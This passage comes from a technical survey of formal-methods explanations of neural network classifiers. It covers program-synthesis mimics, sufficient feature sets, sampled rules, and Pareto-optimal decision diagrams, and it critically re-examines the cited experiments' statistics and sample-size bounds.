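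Bjørner and colleagues' other reason is that the comparisons come out the same if someone brightens an image by adding the same amount to every pixel, or changes its contrast by multiplying every pixel by the same positive number. They conclude that the program would still be correct, but this is true only if the network's answer also stays the same. If the network misclassifies brightened images, the program no longer matches it on those images, and an auditor who relied on the program would miss the fault.

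The features in a table measure different things, so the second grammar compares them only with constants. Bjørner and colleagues tried four sets of constants. For three of the sets, they divided each feature's values into four, six or eight groups with equal numbers of records. For the fourth, they took thresholds from a decision tree, and they call the result the bootstrapped grammar. The smallest of these grammars has only 48 conditions, because it compares each of eight features with three constants, in either direction.

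A richer grammar can make a solver perform worse even when the solver has time to search it. Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019), in *Overfitting in Synthesis*, found that leading SyGuS tools performed significantly worse as the grammar became more expressive. They attribute this partly to overfitting, because a large grammar contains more expressions that fit the examples so far but are wrong in general. They propose searching several grammars side by side. A solver that interleaved these searches solved more problems than the winner of one track of the 2018 SyGuS competition, and was about five times as fast on average.

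The tools that Padhi and colleagues studied have a checker, so if a candidate program overfits, they run another round of the loop. Bjørner and colleagues don't check their mimic programs on new inputs, so an overfitted program becomes the explanation.

### Telling ones from sevens

The image experiment used the 15,170 images of a 1 or a 7 in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network was convolutional, meaning it applied the same small filters across the whole image. It had about 34,000 adjustable weights and classified 99 percent of test images correctly. Bjørner and colleagues synthesised mimic programs from samples of 10 to 100 images and, for comparison, fitted ordinary decision trees to the same samples with scikit-learn.

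cvc5 took 19 seconds on average to synthesise a program from 100 images, and the time rose steeply with the number of images. Scikit-learn was orders of magnitude faster, but its trees used 51 pixels on average, while the mimic programs compared 13. Programs synthesised from only 40 images agreed with the network on about 90 percent of other images, more than the trees did.

The last figure is imprecise because it comes from only 100 comparisons. Bjørner and colleagues tested each program on 10 random images and averaged over 10 runs. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points, so the true agreement could plausibly be from about 83 to 95 percent. They didn't need to use so few images, because the network could have labelled the other 15,000 or so in the collection. Even 1,000 test images for a single program would have cut the standard error on its agreement to about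 one percentage point.

The paper prints one program for 100 images in full. It has 19 comparisons, nested up to six deep, and uses 23 different pixels, compared with an average of 13. Either this program is unusually large or the average counts something else. If the first coordinate is the row, the left-hand pixel in all 19 comparisons lies in rows 4 to 6, near the top of the image, where the horizontal stroke of a 7 would be. This is consistent with the paper's interpretation that the program checks the width of that stroke and the slant and depth of the vertical one.

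Agreement on 100 images is weak evidence that a program this large has captured the network's rule. There are about 10¹¹⁰ ways to choose 19 conditions from 614,656, but only about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images as 1 or 7. Many of those choices amount to the same program, but enough different programs remain for one to fit the sample by accident. No solver could try so many candidates from smallest to largest in 19 seconds, so cvc5 must have built the program another way, and a shorter one may exist.

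One probably exists, because this is among the easier image tasks. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (2019) uses the same 15,170 images, 13,007 of them for training. A decision tree with a single split on one pixel classifies 95.6 percent of the test images correctly. A tree four levels deep, with at most 15 splits, reaches 98.7 percent.

Those trees were trained on the true labels, which the network's answers almost always match. If the network is right 99 percent of the time, the single split must agree with it on between 94.6 and 96.6 percent of images. This one condition would therefore be a shorter explanation than any of the mimic programs, and probably a more faithful one than those made from 40 images. The single split had the advantage of far more training images, but in the black-box setting the network can label as many images as the user likes, and the solver's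 running time limited the mimic programs to 100 images.

It is also hard to see why the comparison trees used 51 pixels. If one split separates about 95 of 100 images, a few more splits should be enough for the rest. Bjørner and colleagues don't explain the number, and until someone does, the fourfold advantage of the mimic programs is doubtful.

### Diabetes records

The second network was the small diabetes classifier with 722 weights described earlier. For samples of up to 200 patients, cvc5 usually found a mimic program in under a second, and only the bootstrapped grammar caused difficulty on some of the larger samples. The programs were about as large as the decision trees for the same patients, but considerably deeper. Greater depth makes a single decision harder to understand, because the reader has to check every condition on the path that leads to it.

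The mimic programs may have been smaller than the trees on MNIST more because of the comparisons they could make than because of the search method. They could compare two pixels, while the trees could only compare one pixel with a constant. On the diabetes table, where both compared one feature with a constant, the programs and trees were the same size.

The size of the diabetes programs grew linearly with the number of patients. If a program had captured the network's rule compactly, its size should have levelled off, because most new patients would already have fitted it. The continued growth means the solver had to keep adding conditions for patients the earlier program got wrong. If the trend continued, a program that matched the network on all of the roughly 614 training records would be about six times as large as one for 100 patients. The tiny-image example, where one comparison was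 still enough after the third image, is therefore not representative of the results on real data.

Mimic programs agreed with the network slightly more often than decision trees did on patients outside the sample, and the bootstrapped grammar did slightly better than the other grammars. The comparison between grammars isn't quite fair, because only the bootstrapped grammar drew on the test data. Bjørner and colleagues took its thresholds from a tree trained on the test part of the table, then measured agreement on test patients.

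They also describe these tests inconsistently. According to the text, they measured agreement on the r test records closest to a chosen patient, and the results run to values of r around 300, but the test set is a fifth of 768 records, or only about 154. The horizontal axis labels r as a distance, which may be correct. This doesn't change the ranking of the methods, but it leaves unclear how many patients each result covers.

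Bjørner and colleagues conclude from the number and depth of the if-then-else statements that people can easily analyse the programs, but they did not test this with human readers. They see more potential in tabular data than in images and planned further studies on tabular data, including a test of how richer grammars affect program size.

### Exact pruning and programs written by language models

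No later work appears to have used SyGuS to explain a whole classifier on harder images or larger tables, but two other lines of research have used parts of the idea.

Vidal and Ferry describe a method by Emine and colleagues (2025) for shrinking a tree ensemble, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, so that the smaller ensemble agrees with the original on every possible input. The method gives each tree a new weight and keeps the total weight as low as possible, which in practice reduces many weights to zero, so those trees can be removed. The learner and checker then alternate until the solver has proved that the two ensembles always agree, which is possible because the solver can inspect the trees. The smaller ensemble may still be far too large for a person to read.

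The other line of work uses a language model to write the programs and does not require exact agreement. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, explain attention heads, the components of a language model that determine how much each word draws on the other words in a text. They recorded each head's attention patterns on simple stories, gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of them, and asked for a Python program that would produce the same patterns from the text alone. Claude then revised each program once, based on where it had done best and worst. The 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, cost about $150 in total.

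A program's score measures how closely its attention weights match the real ones on new stories, with 100 percent meaning they are identical. The best program in the library for each head scored an average of 69 percent for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 79 percent for the larger Llama-3B. For nearly all heads in GPT-2, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head.

Hayes and colleagues also put the programs into the models in place of the heads, a test that none of the experiments on whole classifiers included. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16 percent. In one of the models, TinyLlama, switching off up to about a quarter of the heads did no more damage than replacing the same heads with programs. Hayes and colleagues think the heads easiest to imitate contribute very little to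 the model's output.

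## The fewest features that guarantee a prediction

A set of features is sufficient for a network's prediction on one input if the network returns the same class whenever those features keep their values, whatever values the other features take. Formally, a set S of features of an input x is sufficient for a network f if f(z) = f(x) for every input z that has the same values as x on S. A sufficient set explains only one prediction, but its guarantee extends to untested inputs, whereas a mimic program is certain to match the network only on examples chosen in advance. The abductive explanations mentioned earlier are sufficient sets that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed.

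Querying the network is rarely enough to establish such a guarantee, because there are usually too many inputs to try. Most of the methods below therefore use a solver to analyse the network's weights, rather than treating the network as a black box.

### Minimal sets and smallest sets

The set of all features is always sufficient, so a useful explanation has to be shorter. A sufficient set is subset-minimal if dropping any one of its features breaks the guarantee. It is smallest if no sufficient set for the same prediction has fewer features. Every smallest set is subset-minimal, but a subset-minimal set can be much larger than the smallest one.

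Suppose a lender's network takes three yes/no features: whether the applicant has a guarantor, a steady job and low debt. It approves everyone who has a guarantor or has both a steady job and low debt. For an applicant with all three, {guarantor} is the smallest set of features sufficient to guarantee approval. The set {steady job, low debt} is also sufficient, and neither feature can be removed from it, because the network refuses applicants who have only one of the two and no guarantor. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives a three-feature example with the same structure.

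Both explanations of the approval are correct, though they share no features. An applicant who hears only about the guarantor won't learn that the job and the low debt would also have been enough.

### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard way to find a subset-minimal set is to start with all the features fixed and try to free them one by one. For each feature, a solver looks for an input that matches the original on all the other fixed features but gets a different class. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the feature is freed. Otherwise it stays fixed and doesn't need to be tried again, because freeing more features can only make it easier to change the class.

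The result depends on the order in which the solver tries the features. If it tries the guarantor first, it can free that feature, since a steady job and low debt still guarantee approval. It then has to keep both, and the result is {steady job, low debt}. If it starts with the job, it can free the job and then the debt, which leaves {guarantor}.

In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) applied this procedure to neural networks. In their networks, each hidden neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. They wrote the network as linear constraints, with one yes/no variable per hidden neuron to record which case applies. With 20 hidden neurons there are about a million combinations of cases, and the solver may have to consider all of them for every feature it tries to free.

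To find a smallest set, they used a loop like the one between learner and checker in program synthesis. Each counterexample to a candidate set shows that the explanation must include at least one of the features that changed. In the loan example, the solver might first try {low debt} and find that the network refuses someone with low debt but no guarantor and no job, so the explanation must include the guarantor or the job. The next candidate, {steady job}, fails on someone with no guarantor and high debt, so the explanation must also include the guarantor or the debt. Only the guarantor meets both requirements on its own, and the solver confirms that it is sufficient. The deletion procedure needs one solver call per feature, but this loop can need exponentially many.

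### Twelve tables and pairs of digits

Ignatiev and colleagues tested both procedures on 12 public tables with 9 to 32 features and 164 to 691 records. Each network had one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons and was at least 92 percent accurate. The solver had 1,800 seconds to explain every record in a table. These are the averages per record for half of the tables, with the faster of the two kinds of solver they tried:

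| Table | Features | Size, subset-minimal | Seconds | Size, smallest | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| voting | 16 | 4.6 | 0.13 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| spect | 22 | 7.3 | 0.07 | 6.4 | 0.67 |
| hepatitis | 19 | 11.4 | 0.06 | 9.4 | 2.89 |
| glass | 9 | 7.8 | 0.15 | 7.7 | 0.29 |
| auto | 25 | 20.0 | 0.36 | did not finish | |
| backache | 32 | 19.3 | 0.85 | did not finish | |

Across the 12 tables, a subset-minimal set contained 60.5 percent of the features on average. Ignatiev and colleagues consider this a reasonable reduction that may help people, but they did not test whether it does. The sizes varied widely within a table. In the australian table, one of the 14 features was enough for some records, while others needed all 14. Nine of the 12 tables had at least one record for which the solver could not remove any feature.

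The search for smallest sets did not finish in time on three tables. On the other nine, the smallest sets contained an average of 52.6 percent of the features. The paper compares this with the 60.5 percent in subset-minimal sets across all 12 tables. On the same nine tables, however, the subset-minimal sets contained about 58 percent, so the smallest sets were about a tenth smaller. This like-for-like comparison gives slightly more support than the paper's own averages to its conclusion that smallest sets are seldom worth the extra computation.

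For one member of the US Congress in the voting table, an earlier method needed nine votes to explain why a Bayesian network, a different kind of classifier, predicted "Republican". Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks and needed only three to five votes. They suggest that neural networks may generalise better. However, the nine votes were already the smallest possible set for the Bayesian network, so the difference comes from the classifiers and is not evidence that one explainer is better. The sets also differed among the four neural networks.

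The image experiments used networks of 15 or 20 hidden neurons that told two handwritten digits apart, such as 1 and 3. Finding a subset-minimal set took 53 seconds on average, and the search for a smallest set never finished within an hour. The subset-minimal sets contained 64 percent of the pixels on average, close to the share of features for tabular data. That is about 500 of the 784 pixels, too many conditions for a person to read in a rule.

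The choice of pixels depended heavily on the order of deletion. When the solver worked from the top left to the bottom right, it freed the top of the image and kept the bottom. When it started with the pixels furthest from the centre, it kept the middle. Both sets guarantee the same prediction, so neither shows that the network relies more on one part of the image than on another.

### Why the sets are so long

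A decision tree with a single split on one pixel correctly classifies more than 95 percent of the images of 1s and 7s, as described above. Guaranteeing the predicted class takes hundreds of pixels because the prediction must hold for every possible image that has the same values at those pixels, and almost all possible images look like noise.

Ruling out the last few exceptions to a prediction can take several extra features. Suppose a network approves anyone with at least 10 favourable features out of 20, and an applicant has 15. A sufficient set needs 10 of those 15, because all the other features could turn out unfavourable. If each feature outside the set is independently favourable half the time, fixing only six already gives approval 97 percent of the time. With nine fixed, only one of the 2,048 remaining combinations leads to rejection, and fixing a tenth rules it out.

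The sets are also long because they can only fix features at their exact values. For example, the loan network approves whenever income exceeds debt, and applicant 1 has an income of 80 and a debt of 20. The prediction could change if only the income were fixed, since the debt could be 90, or if only the debt were fixed, since the income could be 10. The only sufficient set therefore contains both features, although the literal "income > debt" describes the network completely.

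Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, allow any formula that guarantees the class, which would include "income > debt". They speed up the search by fixing some neurons in their on or off state for the input being explained. This let them explain deeper networks than similar earlier methods could. They acknowledge that their formulas are still large and complex, and they rely on separate tools to visualise them.

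### Larger networks and smaller changes

Most recent work on images makes the sets smaller by letting each free pixel change by at most a fixed amount, called the radius, instead of taking any value. A small radius also makes the problem easier for the solver, because many neurons stay on or stay off whatever the allowed changes.

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) made the search faster still by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network outputs a range of scores that is certain to contain the original network's score, so any set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the solver can't free a feature in the smaller network, the method splits some merged neurons and tries again. The method cut the average time by 41 percent for handwritten digits, 36 percent for CIFAR-10 (small photographs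 of animals and vehicles) and 56 percent for traffic signs, which still took almost three hours each on average.

The largest network with published sizes and times appears to be the one in De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*. It has about 17 million weights and 230,000 neurons, and it was trained to be easy to verify. The table compares results on images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1.

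| Source | Network | Images | Radius | Pixels kept | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignatiev and colleagues | 15 or 20 hidden neurons | two digits | none | about 500 of 784 | 53 seconds |
| Bassan and colleagues | about 400,000 weights | ten digits | 0.01 | 204 of 784 | limit of 100 seconds |
| Bassan and colleagues | about 4.2 million weights | CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 308 of 1,024 | limit of 1,000 seconds |
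| De Palma and colleagues | about 17 million weights | ten digits | 0.25 | 457 of 784 | 74 minutes |
| De Palma and colleagues | about 17 million weights | CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 733 of 1,024 | 109 minutes |

The networks have grown much larger since 2019, but the explanations of images still contain hundreds of pixels. Each result for the largest network is an average over only three images. On the digits, the solver kept 457 pixels, and for 207 of them it found an altered image that the network classified differently. It hit its limit of 60 seconds per question on the other 250 or so, some of which may therefore be unnecessary.

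The order of deletion also matters. On a much smaller network for traffic signs, De Palma and colleagues kept 852 pixels on average with one published ordering and 287 with their own.

A small radius also weakens the guarantee. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004. The radius of 0.001 for CIFAR-10 is smaller than one step, so the guarantee covers no other image that can be stored this way. Bassan and colleagues chose this radius because the network was not very robust. But when a network is robust, the smallest sufficient set can be empty. For example, the loan network approves everyone within 10 of applicant 1 on both features, so neither feature needs to be fixed. The empty set is correct, but it doesn't help the applicant understand why the network approved the loan.

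Boumazouza and colleagues replaced the exact solver with quick estimates of how far the network's scores could move, so they could free many pixels at once. Checking each pixel separately would not justify this, just as the solver in the guarantor example can free either the guarantor or the job, but not both without breaking the guarantee. They therefore bounded the combined effect of the whole group. Their method produced the first explanations of this type for a ResNet, a common design for deep image networks, on CIFAR-10. The estimates can overstate how far the scores could move, so the sets may include pixels that an exact solver would free.

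Another way to make the problem easier is to change the network. A neural additive model runs a separate small network on each feature and adds up the results. Suppose such a model approves a loan when the total is at least zero. Let dᵢ be the most that feature i's contribution can fall from its current value for an approved applicant when the feature varies. A set of fixed features is sufficient exactly when the applicant's total is at least the sum of dᵢ over the free features. If the total is 3 and the three possible falls are 1, 1.5 and 4, one can free the first two features but not the third. Freeing features in order of dᵢ, smallest first, for as long as the total allows therefore always gives a smallest sufficient set.

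*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) used this to find the smallest sets of features on three tables, again within a fixed radius. The sets contained on average 4.0 features for breast cancer records, 3.8 for a credit table and 5.6 for home loan applications. With a good ordering, the deletion procedure kept 16.3, 3.8 and 9.5. The new method was faster on the first two tables but slower on the third, where it took 318 seconds per explanation compared with 250. People can read sets of this size, but the method works only for additive models.

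### Allowing some exceptions

Another response to long sets is to accept a few exceptions. Koriche and colleagues define the error of a set S as the probability that the network gives a different class to a random input z that agrees with x on S:

error(S) = P( f(z) ≠ f(x) | z agrees with x on S ).

A sufficient set has an error of zero. Allowing a small error can make the set smaller, as in the example with 20 features, but it makes an exact search harder because the solver can no longer stop at the first counterexample. It has to calculate what share of the inputs are counterexamples.

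Anchors, a widely used explainer from 2018 by the three researchers behind the program prototype described above, avoids this by sampling. It looks for a short rule and estimates the rule's precision, which is one minus the error. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, checked these estimates. They used networks whose weights are all 1 or −1, because a solver can turn such a network into a logical formula. A model counter, a program that estimates how many assignments satisfy a formula, then gave the precision as

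(number of inputs that match the rule and get the predicted class) / (number of inputs that match the rule).

They generated rules for 300 people from each of three tables. Anchors reported an average precision above 0.99 on all three. The second column shows the average gap between the reported precision and the precision counted over all inputs. The third column shows the same gap when counting only inputs that differ from the original person in at most half of the features outside the rule.

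| Table | Gap, all inputs | Gap, nearby inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Lending (loan applications) | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Recidivism (released prisoners) | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Adult (income) | 0.34 | 0.20 |

On Adult, a rule that supposedly held 99 percent of the time held for only about 65 percent of all matching inputs. Part of the gap may arise because the count gives equal weight to every combination of feature values, however unlikely, while Anchors may not have sampled them equally. The rules held more often for inputs near the original person, but even there the gap was about 20 points on two of the tables.

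The counts are estimates. At the settings used, the model counter guarantees only that each count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count, with 80 percent confidence. Narodytska and colleagues rely on earlier tests in which the typical error was about 4 percent. If their own counts were that accurate, the errors were too small to explain the gaps.

For images, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* reports that the share of sets from Anchors that were fully sufficient within the radius was 25 percent for digits, 17 percent for traffic signs and 3 percent for CIFAR-10. Full sufficiency is a much stricter test than precision, because a set fails it if there is a single exception.

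In their work on additive models, Bassan and colleagues made one of the few direct measurements of how much shorter sets become without proof. They replaced each solver call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. The sets shrank from 3.8 to 2.7 features on the credit table and from 5.6 to 3.0 on the home loans, and each took only 5 to 7 seconds to find. However, only 31 percent of the credit sets and 25 percent of the home loan sets were sufficient. The paper doesn't report how often the others failed, so some may have had very few exceptions.

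### Rules fitted to samples

Koriche and colleagues explain black-box classifiers with the size-limited rules described earlier, which carry a guarantee on their average error. They tested the method on neural networks trained on 25 public tables, explaining 100 randomly chosen inputs from each table. They divided every attribute into three bins, which gave the inputs an average of 60 yes/no features.

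With at most five features, the average error was below 20 percent on 20 of the 25 tables and below 10 percent on nine. The highest errors were 58 percent for a table of skin diseases and 66 percent for one of tumours, where five features were clearly too few. Anchors had a higher error on every table, partly because its rules sometimes predicted a different class from the network's. Koriche and colleagues did not compute strictly sufficient sets for the same networks, so their experiment can't show how many more features would be needed if no errors were allowed.

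The solver often used its full 60 seconds for one explanation. A simplified version that counts only some of the errors took from under a second to 36 seconds, and was usually a little less accurate.

The random test inputs in this study were often impossible. Iris has four measurements, each split into three bins, which gives 12 yes/no features. Koriche and colleagues drew each feature independently, with a 50 percent chance of yes. A measurement falls into exactly one of its bins three times in eight, and all four do so in about 2 percent of the inputs. The other 98 percent describe impossible flowers, for example ones with petals that are both short and long. The reported 2 percent error on Iris was therefore measured mostly on flowers that can't exist, and the error on real ones could be higher or lower.

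## The trade-off between size and accuracy

The size-limited rules of Koriche and colleagues require the user to pick a limit without knowing how it affects accuracy. If the user picks five features, a sixth might have halved the error, or three might have been almost as accurate. Two tools, Synplicate and ALPO, instead compute a range of explanations, from short and inaccurate to long and accurate, so that the user can compare them before choosing.

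### Pareto-optimal explanations

One explanation dominates another if it is at least as good on both size and accuracy and better on one of them. An explanation is Pareto-optimal if no other explanation in the permitted class dominates it.

In the loan example, the formula "income > 50 and debt < 50" agrees with the network on nine of the ten applicants. The single literal "debt < 50" also agrees on nine, disagreeing only on applicant 8, so it dominates the longer formula. "Income > 25 and debt < 50" agrees on all ten. This formula and "debt < 50" are both Pareto-optimal, and the choice between them depends on whether the user thinks agreement on one more applicant is worth a second literal.

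Many methods settle this choice in advance by adding the two measures into a single score. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) gives the usual form, in which the search minimises

disagreement with the classifier + λ · size.

The number λ (lambda) is the penalty for each unit of size. Each value of λ gives one explanation, and few users could say beforehand how many extra errors they would accept to make an explanation one literal shorter.

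Trying many values of λ can still miss some Pareto-optimal explanations, because they don't have the best score for any value. Suppose three explanations have one, two and three literals and disagree with the classifier on 20, 16 and 2 of 100 inputs. All three are Pareto-optimal. The second has a better score than the first only if the penalty per literal is less than 4 errors, and a better score than the third only if the penalty is more than 14. No penalty meets both conditions, so the search never returns the second explanation, even though it is the best one for a user who wants at most two literals.

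In *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*, Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021) designed Synplicate to find every Pareto-optimal combination of scores. They compared it with MinDS, an existing tool that uses a single score, which they ran with 15 values of the weight λ. Some of Synplicate's explanations had no counterpart among those from MinDS. They add that single-score tools can return the same explanation for different weights.

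If size is a whole number, such as a count of nodes, a simpler way to find all the combinations is to run an exact solver once for each size limit. Vidal and Ferry point out that exact solvers already exist for decision trees and rule sets, and that these solvers can explain a classifier if its outputs are used in place of the true labels.

One extreme of the trade-off is the smallest explanation that makes no errors. Vidal and Ferry describe a 2020 method that finds it for tree ensembles by building the smallest single decision tree that gives the same answer as the ensemble on every input. Even checking whether a given tree matches an ensemble on every input is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

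### Turning the search into a satisfiability problem

Synplicate builds decision diagrams, which work like decision trees except that several branches can lead to the same node, so identical parts don't have to be repeated. Each node applies a predicate, which sorts inputs into a few groups. For example, one predicate sorts aircraft by their starting distance from the runway's centreline (within 0.5 metres, 0.5 to 2.5 metres, 2.5 to 3.5 metres, or further). The user supplies the predicates and the maximum number of nodes.

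The tool then describes all the permitted diagrams in one large logical formula and passes it to a solver for weighted maximum satisfiability. The solver chooses values for yes/no variables that satisfy every hard clause and make the total weight of the satisfied soft clauses as large as possible.

The hard clauses ensure that the variables describe a valid diagram. Some variables encode each node's predicate, and others encode where its branches lead. Each node has exactly one predicate, and its branches can lead only to later nodes or to a class, which rules out loops. Other hard clauses define a variable for each sampled input that is true exactly when the diagram and the black box give that input the same class.

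The soft clauses encode accuracy and simplicity. Each sample has a soft clause that adds weight if the diagram gets that sample right. Other soft clauses add weight for each node the diagram leaves unused and each use of a predicate the user prefers. A user who cares more about some inputs can give those samples higher weights.

### Splitting the space around each solution

Each run of the solver maximises a weighted sum, so it finds only one Pareto-optimal diagram. Synplicate finds the others by rerunning the solver with limits on the explainability score, which measures simplicity and the use of preferred predicates on a scale from 0 to 1.

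Three diagrams in the paper's aircraft example have accuracy and explainability scores of (0.61, 0.95), (0.90, 0.89) and (0.94, 0.71). With equal weights, the solver could find the second diagram first, because it has the highest total. No other diagram could then match it on both scores and beat it on one, and diagrams that beat it on neither score can be ignored. Synplicate therefore searches two regions, one containing diagrams with higher accuracy but explainability below 0.89, and the other containing diagrams with lower accuracy but explainability above 0.89. It might find the (0.94, 0.71) diagram in the first region and the (0.61, 0.95) diagram in the second. Each new solution splits its region again.

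Sometimes the solver returns a diagram that an earlier one dominates, such as the one scoring (0.88, 0.80) in this example. Synplicate discards it and continues searching below 0.80. The search always ends because the tool rounds the explainability weights to two decimals, so there are finitely many possible scores. Torfah and colleagues prove that the search finds one diagram for every Pareto-optimal pair of scores. A user can also steer the search by asking for a simpler or more accurate diagram after each result.

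### A taxiing monitor and two networks

Torfah and colleagues tested Synplicate on three black boxes, with diagrams of up to seven nodes.

The first comes from a simulated aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to follow the centreline of a runway. A monitor uses the time of day, the clouds and the starting position to decide whether to trust the camera system. Synplicate explains this monitor, which is a decision tree with more than 800 nodes, trained on data from 200 simulations. The paper's conclusion lists this among its explanations of neural networks, but the diagrams reproduce decisions made by the tree without a network.

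The second black box is a loan network with five hidden layers of 200 units each. Torfah and colleagues trained it on 100,000 invented records. Most applicants under 30 were refused, and so were most applicants aged 30 to 49 with a monthly income below $6,000. Credit score and number of dependents were random.

Only the third network was trained on real data. It has three hidden layers of 200 units and predicts whether an automatic theorem prover will solve a problem, using two features of the problem's logical clauses. Its six predicates are different ways of dividing these two features into ranges.

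The table gives the results for two values of the error margin ε, which determines the number of samples. The times are for finding one diagram.

| Black box | ε | Samples | Pareto-optimal diagrams | Median seconds | Longest, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing monitor | 0.05 | 333 | 7 | 5.7 | 389 |
| Taxiing monitor | 0.03 | 555 | 5 | 11.2 | 617 |
| Loan network | 0.05 | 365 | 7 | 9.0 | 388 |
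| Loan network | 0.03 | 608 | 4 | 18.0 | 1,299 |
| Theorem prover | 0.05 | 338 | 4 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Theorem prover | 0.03 | 703 | 3 | 3.6 | 18.1 |

The solver usually needed less than 20 seconds, but the slowest diagram for the loan network took almost 22 minutes. MinDS also had a few very slow runs on the taxiing monitor, which suggests that the variation comes partly from the problem itself.

The larger samples produced fewer Pareto-optimal diagrams, even though a larger sample can reveal smaller differences in accuracy. Some of the seven options for the monitor and the loan network therefore probably appeared only by chance in the smaller sample.

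### What the taxiing diagrams offer

The paper gives scores only for the three taxiing diagrams above. "Accuracy" here means fidelity, measured on the random inputs that the solver used to build the diagrams.

The middle diagram, with an accuracy of 0.90 and an explainability of 0.89, is easy to put into words. The monitor treats the camera as reliable at any time if the aircraft starts within 0.5 metres of the centreline, and only in the morning if it starts between 0.5 and 2.5 metres away. The most accurate diagram is 4 points more accurate than this one, but its explainability is only 0.71. The simplest diagram is 29 points less accurate than the middle one, and its explainability is only 0.06 higher. Few users would want the simplest diagram after seeing all three, and a tool that returns a single explanation can't offer this comparison.

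The explainability score depends on preferences as well as size. In their conference slides, Torfah and colleagues give time of day a weight of 4, starting position 2, and clouds and rain 1 each. A user with other preferences would get a different set of Pareto-optimal diagrams. The scores also rest on the assumption that fewer nodes make a diagram easier to understand, which the experiments didn't test.

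### How many samples the guarantee needs

Synplicate finds the best diagrams for the sample, but the user wants to know how well they match the black box on all inputs. Torfah and colleagues use two bounds from learning theory. The first assumes that some diagram in the class matches the black box exactly.

Under this assumption, the argument behind pacX's random tests extends to the whole class at once. Any one diagram with an error of ε or more matches all m samples with probability at most e^(−εm), so in a class of N diagrams, the probability that any bad one matches every sample is at most N · e^(−εm). This is no more than δ when

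m ≥ ln(N/δ) / ε.

The exact diagram matches every sample, so the most accurate diagram the solver finds must also match every sample. With probability 1 − δ, this diagram is not a bad one.

If no diagram matches exactly, even the best one makes errors. The sample then has to be large enough to estimate the error of every diagram in the class, which is much harder than exposing the bad ones through a single mistake. The second bound is

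m ≥ 2 · ln(2N/δ) / ε².

With ε = δ = 0.05, the taxiing run used 333 samples. The first bound gives this number if ln(N/δ) is about 16.65. Then ln(2N/δ) is about 17.34, and the second bound requires 2 × 17.34 / 0.0025, or roughly 13,900 samples, about 42 times as many. The solver's formula grows in proportion to the sample, and some diagrams were already difficult for the solver at a few hundred samples.

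### Does any diagram match the monitor exactly?

Torfah and colleagues report a best accuracy of 0.94 for the monitor, which contradicts the assumption that some permitted diagram matches it exactly. Such a diagram would agree with the monitor on every sample, whichever samples the tool drew. The solver finds the most accurate diagram in the class, so it would have reported an accuracy of 1. Instead, every permitted diagram disagreed with the monitor on at least about 20 of the 333 samples.

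An exact match is unlikely anyway because the predicates, like the thresholds in pacX's formulas for Iris, are coarse. They divide the time of day into three groups, clouds into six and starting position into four, which gives only 72 kinds of situation. A tree with more than 800 nodes can make much finer distinctions.

The loan network has a similar problem. Its training data follow rules that change at ages 30 and 50, but the age predicate divides applicants at 35 and 60. If the network learned the rules, it approves a 32-year-old with a high income and refuses a 25-year-old with the same income. Both are under 35, so no diagram can distinguish them if their other features fall into the same groups.

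The second bound still applies without the assumption. For 333 samples it gives an ε of 0.32, so one can be 95 percent confident that the most accurate diagram on the sample is within 32 percentage points of the best in the class. The same reasoning limits the gap between any diagram's accuracy on the sample and its overall accuracy to 16 points, so the diagram that scored 0.94 could have a true fidelity as low as 0.78. Torfah and colleagues acknowledge that, without the assumption, the best diagram in the class need not be close to the black box, but they use the smaller sample sizes in all their experiments.

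The number 333 looks slightly too small even for the first bound. It corresponds to a class of about 850,000 diagrams, but there are more than that among just the diagrams that test the starting position first and then test the clouds on each of the four branches. These diagrams use five nodes and have 24 endings, each of which can be either output class, so there are 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million), and no two make the same decisions. A class of that size would need 393 samples, and the full class with seven nodes is larger. Torfah and colleagues may have excluded some diagrams without mentioning it.

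The diagrams may be more accurate than the guarantee implies. The user can test a chosen diagram on new random inputs, as with an uncertified pacX formula. About 740 inputs are enough to measure its fidelity to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, however many diagrams the class contains. This takes far less computation than running the solver on 13,900 samples.

### Searching first and checking afterwards

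Synplicate's solver must rule out every better diagram before it returns one, so it can run for a long time and return nothing. Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), a group that includes all five Synplicate authors, replaced it with a faster search that gives a weaker guarantee. Their tool, ALPO, builds ordinary decision trees in two phases.

The first phase uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in game-playing programs. The search starts with an empty node and fills it with either a class or a test on a feature. A test creates new empty nodes, which the search fills in the same way until the tree is complete. It then scores the tree on accuracy and explainability and uses the scores to decide which choices to explore next. It keeps every tree that no other tree found so far dominates, so the user can stop it at any time and still have results.

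In the second phase, a satisfiability solver checks each of these candidate trees. It looks for a tree that dominates the candidate but is better by no more than a set amount on each score. In the main experiments, the limits were ten correct samples and five points of explainability. If the solver finds such a tree, that tree replaces the candidate and the check starts again. If the solver proves that none exists, the candidate is locally Pareto-optimal.

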